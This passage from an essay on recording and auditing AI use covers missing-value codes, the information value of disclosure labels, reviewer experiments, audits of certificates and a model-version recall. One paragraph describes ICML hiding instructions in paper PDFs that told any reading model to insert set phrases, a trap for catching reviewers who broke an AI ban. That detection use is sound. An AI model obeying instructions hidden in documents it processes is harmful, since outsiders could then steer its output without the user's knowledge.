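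Two people may also give different accounts of the same event. An editor might note that the Introduction reads as though ChatGPT wrote all of it, while the author recorded rewriting one paragraph by hand. W3C handles this with bundles, which are named sets of statements, each with its own author and date, so both accounts stay in the record.

### No, not asked and not known

After the journal with 1,000 papers exempts polishing, 950 papers a year have no disclosure. Of these, 600 involved no AI, 300 involved AI only for polishing, and 50 involved AI drafting or analysis that should have been disclosed. If the database stores "no" for AI use in all 950, 350 of the entries are wrong.

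Health records have had the same problem for much longer, and HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes codes for the reasons a value may be missing. HL7's *SDOH Clinical Care*, a guide to recording patients' social circumstances, uses six of them. Four carry over directly to AI use:

| Entry | HL7 code | When to use it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | No code needed, since this is an answer | The form asked, and the author reported no use |
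| Not asked | not-asked | The form had no question about this kind of use |
| Not known | asked-unknown | The form asked, and the author didn't know |
| Declined | asked-declined | The form asked, and the author refused to answer |
| Withheld | masked | The answer exists but is confidential |

Recording "not asked" matters most when a rule changes, because it marks where a data series ends. After the journal exempts AI polishing from disclosure, it should record "not asked" for polishing in every new submission, even though leaving the field blank would be easier.

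The required fields on ClinicalTrials.gov have changed considerably over 25 years as laws and policies changed. One of its displays lists every current field for every study and marks a required field "not provided" if it is empty. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Study Record Information Displays in the Modernized ClinicalTrials.gov* (2024), from the library that runs the register, that field may have been optional or may not have existed when the sponsor registered the study. A sponsor who ignored a requirement therefore looks the same as one who registered before it existed, unless the reader checks the date of first submission and works out which fields applied then.

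Separating "no" from "no available information" is equally useful in research on the rules themselves. Bhavsar, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers*, checked whether 162 publishers required authors to disclose chatbot use. They recorded 46 as "yes", one as "no" and 115 as having no available information. If they had used only "yes" and "no", they would have reported that 116 publishers didn't require disclosure, when only one had said so.

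Records should give dates only as precisely as they are known. About 8.5% of the papers in the main set of journals that Cokyasar studied were given a publication date of 1 January because the database had only the year and filled in the rest. Including them would have made words typical of language models look about 5% more common every January than in other months. An author who remembers only that the grammar check took place in March 2025 should enter "March 2025", not "1 March 2025".

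### Translating categories, and what can't be translated

A translation table lists each category on the old form beside its nearest equivalent under the new rule. For a journal that moves from its own list of tasks to Wiley's trigger, it might look like this:

| Old category | New category | Can the journal convert old entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translation | Yes |
| Drafting | Developing text | Yes |
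| Spelling and grammar | Exempt | Yes, but later years have no figures to compare |
| Language editing | Exempt, or substantial editing | Only where the record describes the changes |

The last row is the difficult one. Suppose 120 old entries are marked "language editing". An editor could reread a random 40 of those papers beside their earlier drafts and find that AI had substantially rewritten 10. The journal could then estimate that about 30 of the 120 would count under the new rule, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 45. The estimate is good enough to adjust an annual total, but the journal still wouldn't know which of the other 80 papers are affected. A better method is to ask authors both the old and the new question for a few months around the change. Whoever writes the table should date it and keep earlier versions, because the translations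 are judgements too.

A journal can merge detailed categories into broader ones, but it can't split a broad category using the old records alone. If the original form's only question had been "Did you use AI?", the journal would have 200 "yes" entries and no way to find the 50 that concerned drafting or analysis. Asking the authors again would help a little in the first few months, but later many would have forgotten, changed jobs or lost their chat histories.

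Losing some fields from a record does more damage than losing others. A missing model version can sometimes be recovered from an exact date, if the company published which model its chatbot used that day and the author didn't choose a different one. If the date is missing too, the version is probably lost, as it is for many Linux kernel commits labelled only "LLM". The name of the person who checked the output, and how they checked it, are usually recorded nowhere else.

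An institution that no longer wants a piece of information should at least keep the old database column and record the date it stopped collecting the data. Deleting the column would also erase the data from past years.

### Is it worth recording more than the rule requires?

People who keep such records spend time on information that no current rule requires, and an opponent in a lawsuit may later ask for it. Both objections have some merit, but they apply to different parts of the record.

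Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to keep these records. Cwik acknowledges that the proposed fields haven't been tested for how burdensome they are or whether people would use them. If a note takes two minutes and a paper involves fifteen uses worth noting, the author spends half an hour, which is little for a paper that took a year but harder to justify for a ten-line patch. Maintaining prompts and full outputs takes much more staff time. The tool, version, date and task take seconds to write down and are among the hardest facts to recover later, so they seem worth recording for every use, including polishing.

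Disclosing a lawyer's prompts or an inventor's log can create legal risk, though a model's name and a date rarely do. Cwik suggests keeping sensitive material private, or publishing a redacted version or a general description of the prompts. W3C's example of the two reports similarly refers to archived emails by their addresses, and only W3C members can open some of them, so a public record can point to a document without revealing its contents.

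Having no record is also risky, because an author without notes may forget to disclose a use of AI, and ICMJE warns that failing to disclose may count as misconduct. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing AI use in advance can help authors whose work a detector wrongly flags, because it shows how much use they reported before anyone accused them. Private notes could do the same, but only if the author can prove they wrote them before the accusation.

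The objection is strongest for personal data. European data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as far as they need it for a stated purpose, and "a future rule might require it" is a weak purpose. This restriction affects the names of the people who checked the output and any information about patients or clients in a prompt, but not a version number. A journal could store the task, tool, version, date and rule version for each use, and describe the checker as "an author" or "a statistician". The author would keep the names, prompts and drafts for a period fixed in advance, because deleting files after a dispute has begun can bring penalties.

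## What reviewers and auditors can learn from the records

Editors, judges, software maintainers and auditors usually consult a record of AI use to learn at least one of five things: which work needs closer review, who is responsible for it, whether anyone checked it, which other work came from a model that later proved faulty, and how much of the work is AI-made.

### What each question requires

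Reviewers and auditors need to know which parts of a work AI produced, and what it decided there, to choose what to examine more closely. A name and a signature show who is responsible for the work. A record of a check needs to include who did it, when, and what they compared with what. Finding the work affected by a faulty model requires the model's exact version to be recorded with every piece of work it was used on, in a form that software can search. Measuring AI use requires everyone to answer the disclosure question, including people who used no AI.

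| Question | Journals | US patents | Courts | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which work needs closer review? | Partly; most statements concern polishing | No; the details stay in private notebooks | Partly; a notice covers the whole brief, and a few judges ask for the passages | Only if the contributor explains it in a note or cover letter |
| Who answers for it? | The authors | The inventors, and whoever signs the filing | Whoever signs | Whoever signs off |
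| Did anyone check it? | Often a general promise | A signature that implies a reasonable inquiry | A signature or certificate, without the checks behind it | A sign-off and sometimes a reviewer's name |
| What else came from the faulty model? | Sometimes; many rules don't ask for the version | Only private notebooks could show it | Rarely; some forms name the program | Only commits labelled under the original rule |
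| How much is AI-made? | An undercount | Unknown | Unknown | A partial count until October 2026 |

Records in all four settings can identify a responsible person, because an institution can refuse unsigned work. They are least useful for tracing a faulty model, which depends on details that people must remember to write down.

A short statement can answer most of these questions. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, a study of AI code reviewers, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models they tested, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the paper. Two models sorted the reviews into categories, one of them settled the disagreements, and "no person checked these codes". For another set of labels, each of the three authors checked 30 of the 90 items. A sceptical reader can therefore start with the unchecked categories. The statement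 is vaguer about the statistics, which the authors say they "reviewed" without explaining how.

### How much a yes-or-no label tells a reader

A label that records only whether someone used AI is less useful for choosing what to review when most of the work carries it. Suppose a maintainer receives 1,000 patches and has time to read 100 closely. If AI helped with 100 of them and the labels are honest, the maintainer can read every AI-assisted patch. If AI helped with 950, the maintainer needs some other way to choose 100 of them.

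Information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a share *p* of the work involved AI, an accurate label carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. At 50% use, the label is as hard to predict as a coin toss and carries 1 bit. At 95%, the answer "AI used" carries only 0.074 bits, because the reader would have guessed it, while the rare answer "no AI" carries 4.32. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. At 99% use it falls to 0.08. These are upper limits, since missing and false labels make the answer less reliable.

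In one field the value has already reached zero. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the compulsory AI statements of 160 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027. None reported using no AI. One mentioned AI only as part of its method, and the team sorted the other 159 by the most that AI had done:

- 61 used it for help with writing;
- 37 used it for code;
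- 37 used it for research help, such as feedback on the design of experiments;
- 24 had an AI agent do research work largely on its own.

A label with the four levels would give a reader about 1.9 bits of information per paper, close to the maximum of 2 for four categories, while a yes-or-no label would give none for these papers. Reviewers with little time could use the four-level label to find the 24 papers that relied on agents.

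Judging papers by their AI-use labels also gives authors a reason to report less AI involvement. Leysen and colleagues took 150 of the papers, swapped in different AI statements, and had six AI models review the versions assigned to them, producing 23,652 reviews. Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research did not significantly change any model's ratings. A statement that an agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered three models' ratings, and all six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said AI had done everything. In a simulation where a single AI reviewer made the decisions, authors who disclosed an agent and faced a significant penalty lost 8 to 18 percentage points more of their acceptances than they would have lost from a second review alone.

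Real conferences use several human reviewers, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests how people react to the statement alone. But authors may already be cautious. In most of the real statements, they write that AI "assisted" or "helped", which could mean that an agent ran everything or only fixed a plot.

### Whether labels change how people review

Telling reviewers that AI wrote something is useful if they then review it differently. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so differences in the code couldn't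 explain differences in attention.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many said they had been more thorough, but their eyes moved across the lines in jumps of the same length as before, which suggests that they scanned no more closely. The study didn't measure whether they found more faults, and they could have spent the extra time thinking carefully or only been distracted by the label.

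The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 used the prompt. Some treated it as a specification and compared the code with it to see whether the tool had done what it was asked. A bare "AI-generated" label doesn't allow this check, which is a good reason to let reviewers see the prompt, or a summary of it, even if the public record leaves it out.

AI disclosure had less effect at Microsoft. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four pieces of code in late 2025. The commit message stated whether the author had used AI, and a label gave the author's rank. The AI statement had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. But engineers rated the same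 code higher when it was labeled as a senior colleague's. The experiment could therefore detect the effect of a label that participants noticed, but it didn't test whether everyone had read the AI statement, which appeared in the commit message without highlighting.

Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, summarised by Butler and colleagues, found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The two studies suggest that the stigma fades as reviewers start using AI, which should make contributors more willing to disclose. Reviewers may also stop reacting to the label at all. Microsoft's engineers left no more comments on the labelled code than on the rest.

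Neither experiment shows that a label helps reviewers catch more errors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written code, says researchers still need to evaluate how evidence such as provenance traces and test logs affects review. A software company could test this itself by planting known faults in a few dozen changes, showing half its reviewers a detailed record and the other half a plain label, and counting the faults each group finds.

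### Whether people did the checks they certified

The best measurement of whether people keep the promises they sign about AI use comes from peer review, where some reviewers agreed not to use it at all. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each of its 2026 reviewers one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review but not for judging the work. To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers' PDF files telling any model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output.

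The trap flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reviewers who had explicitly agreed to the rules. An anonymous survey and a detector suggested that model use was much more common. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model. The detector, Pangram, classed only 52.2% of the sampled reviews for papers under the ban as human-written.

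The survey's 22.5% is not a precise rate, because the survey left out reviewers whom the trap had caught and anyone could decline to answer. The detector's figure is probably too high, since such tools often misclassify human writing that AI has only polished. Still, even the survey figure is many times the share that the trap caught. The ban had some effect, though. Among reviewers whom ICML randomly assigned to a rule, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. A promise to follow a rule changes some people's behavior, but auditors can't treat it as evidence of compliance.

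US federal court filings also show that a signature often accompanies work nobody checked, even though lawyers vouch for their filings by signing them under Rule 11. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) lists 50 federal Rule 11 cases about invented material, nearly all of them after the 2023 New York case that was meant as a warning. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters that involve AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count is hard to reconcile with the decline Charlotin reported for the year. The failure rate is unknown because no one has counted how many signed filings were accurate.

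In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, then an assistant US attorney, had used an AI tool to draft a brief and failed to verify it. The court publicly reprimanded him. It knew immediately from his signature whom to hold responsible, but it took an investigation to establish that he had not checked the brief.

Auditors should also compare the date of each check with the date of the final version. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and didn't verify the citations after the program had altered them. The court found 28 false or misleading citations across eleven filings. A table of checks completed before the last AI edit would have missed any errors that edit introduced.

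Scientific references offer a similar test, because authors take responsibility for every one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The study found that one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Nobody can have opened those references, and the share of papers with unchecked references must be higher, because citing a real paper without reading it leaves no such trace.

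Invented references can also help an editor choose which manuscripts to read closely. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that by August 2025 they were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that a preprint server's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators don't systematically check references, so invented ones tend to occur alongside other problems. Unlike an AI label, this signal doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

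Some certificates are worded so that they can reveal a missing check. Judge John Cronan of the federal court in Manhattan requires lawyers who used AI on a filing to certify whether they personally reviewed it for accuracy and, if they did, to give details, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). The answer carries some information because a lawyer could truthfully say no. A fixed sentence that everyone must sign carries almost no information, for the same reason as a label used 99% of the time. The details are more informative still, because a false account of specific checks is harder to invent and easier to disprove than a false yes.

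An auditor can estimate how often certificates are false by drawing a random sample and repeating the checks. Suppose a court looks up every authority cited in 100 randomly chosen certified briefs. If five briefs cite a case that doesn't exist, the best estimate is that 5% of certificates are false. If none does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 100 would contain no false certificates.

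Software can reduce the work of checking citations but can't yet do all of it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced, caught 84.4%, but judging from its overall score, roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. All the models had trouble with subtle errors and with paywalled cases in commercial databases. A court could use such a tool to decide which briefs a clerk should read.

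### Asking about AI or asking about checks

If labels become less informative to reviewers each year and signed promises are unreliable, an institution has to decide which of the two to improve. Some people would drop AI disclosure and ask for proof that all work, with or without AI, has been checked. Ontario's certificate of authenticity, which covers every written brief, is the closest existing example.

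The best-known legal argument on this side appeared within months of the first court orders. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) called the judges' standing orders redundant because Rule 11 already covered the misconduct. If the threat of Rule 11 penalties didn't deter a lawyer, they wrote, it was hard to imagine what one judge's order would add. They also warned that the orders left lawyers unsure whether to report a tool such as Grammarly, might expose legal strategy, and could discourage people without lawyers from using AI at all. They argued that procedural rules should not need revising for each new technology, and three years of rewritten rules have borne that out.

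Grossman and colleagues don't ask for proof of checking, though. They thought the existing signature requirement was enough, and preferred that courts wanting to do more use simple notices or court-wide rules adopted after public comment. Rodriguez's cases are the strongest evidence against relying on the signature. Rodriguez proposes strengthening Rule 11, for instance by no longer protecting people who withdraw a challenged filing in time if it contains invented law.

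Mirończuk distinguishes documenting AI use from being able to defend the results. He still wants authors to document models that wrote analysis code or produced data, but proposes no new requirement. Editors can learn more about an author's understanding from a reply to reviewers or from live questioning than from a disclosure form.

Rules that require checking also cover mistakes people make without AI, which a rule aimed only at AI would miss. Forrest, a former federal judge quoted in *Judges' AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*, recalled that long before generative AI, lawyers often cited cases that didn't support their arguments. Of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.

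Defenders of disclosure answer that AI errors differ in kind from human ones, that review time is scarce, and that nobody can trace a fault without knowing which model was used. Some evidence suggests that the errors do differ in kind. Demir gave language models legal passages, each with a list of rulings, or holdings, for which the court might have cited a case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, none of the listed holdings was correct, and the models could answer that none was. Six models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. A lawyer who has found no supporting case usually knows it, so a reviewer has more reason to doubt a citation that fits the argument neatly when AI drafted the text.

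For code, the evidence is mostly opinion. Khojah and colleagues interviewed practitioners, some of whom believed that AI makes a wider range of mistakes than people do, including logical errors that pass the tests. Others expected fewer logical errors from AI but poorer style. Both groups changed what they looked for when they saw the label. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes developers who raise a more solid difference, which is that when a model wrote the code, there may be no one to ask why it works as it does.

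The shortage of reviewing time is easier to demonstrate. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. A federal judge in Mississippi, whom Rodriguez quotes, described a "creation-response imbalance" in which one party can produce a fake brief with a click, and the other side and the court must then work out which parts are true. In one case, a court approved about 253 hours of lawyers' time spent on filings with invented citations. The kernel maintainers who wanted a signal to help them adjust their reviews were responding to the same pressure. Proof that work has been checked doesn't remove this pressure, because someone has to read the proof.

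### A recall with and without the model's version

Tracing is the one task that checking rules can't do well, and an example with invented numbers shows its value. A company accepts 10,000 code changes in a year. AI helped with 4,000 of them, including 600 from one release of one model. The model's developer then announces that this release often omits the check on the size of an uploaded file, so an attacker can crash the program. The release omitted the check in 60 changes, and the company's reviewers caught 40 of these before accepting them. The other 20 are in use, and re-examining a change takes half an hour.

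The table assumes that the records are complete and honest. It also assumes that programmers used oversized files to test three-quarters of the changes, both overall and in the faulty release, and that such a test reliably exposes the flaw.

| What the records contain | Changes to re-examine | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that someone reviewed each change | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Whether AI helped | 4,000 | 2,000 |
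| What each check tested, with nothing about AI | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| The model's version | 600 | 300 |
| The model's version and what each check tested | 150 | 75 |

The general promise doesn't narrow the search, because every change has it, including the twenty with the flaw. A record of the actual tests narrows the search more than a yes-or-no AI label does, which supports the case for proof of checking. A record of the AI version narrows it even more, and the two records together reduce the work to a sixtieth or less of what is needed with the promise alone. Dates could make a yes-or-no label more useful. If the faulty release was available for only three months of the year and people used AI at a steady rate, the 4,000 candidates would fall to about 1,000.

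Supporters of checking rules can fairly object that a company wouldn't re-examine 10,000 changes by hand for a missing size check. The mistake has a recognisable form, so a scanning program could search all the code in minutes and would also find it in human work. Knowing the model version matters most for faults a program can't recognise, such as a model's habit of rounding money in the wrong direction, which looks deliberate.

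The larger objection is that many AI-assisted changes would have no label. About a tenth of changes to Linux 7.3 had an AI label, so if AI had helped with 40% of all changes, only a quarter of the AI-assisted ones were labelled. At that rate the company's search by version would find 150 of the 600 changes. The other 450, with about fifteen of the twenty flaws, would be among 9,000 unlabelled changes. A manager who took the labelled list as complete would close the recall with most of the flaws still in the code. Version records that tools write automatically would cover more of the AI-assisted changes, but not code that programmers paste in from elsewhere.

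Recording the model version also matters more when the finished work is hard to check without it. A judge or an editor gains little from knowing which model suggested a citation, because they can look up the citation. A statistical analysis, like the code in the recall, is harder to check. If a model release turned out to mishandle missing data, the published tables would look normal, and an editor would have no practical way to find the affected papers unless the authors had named the release.
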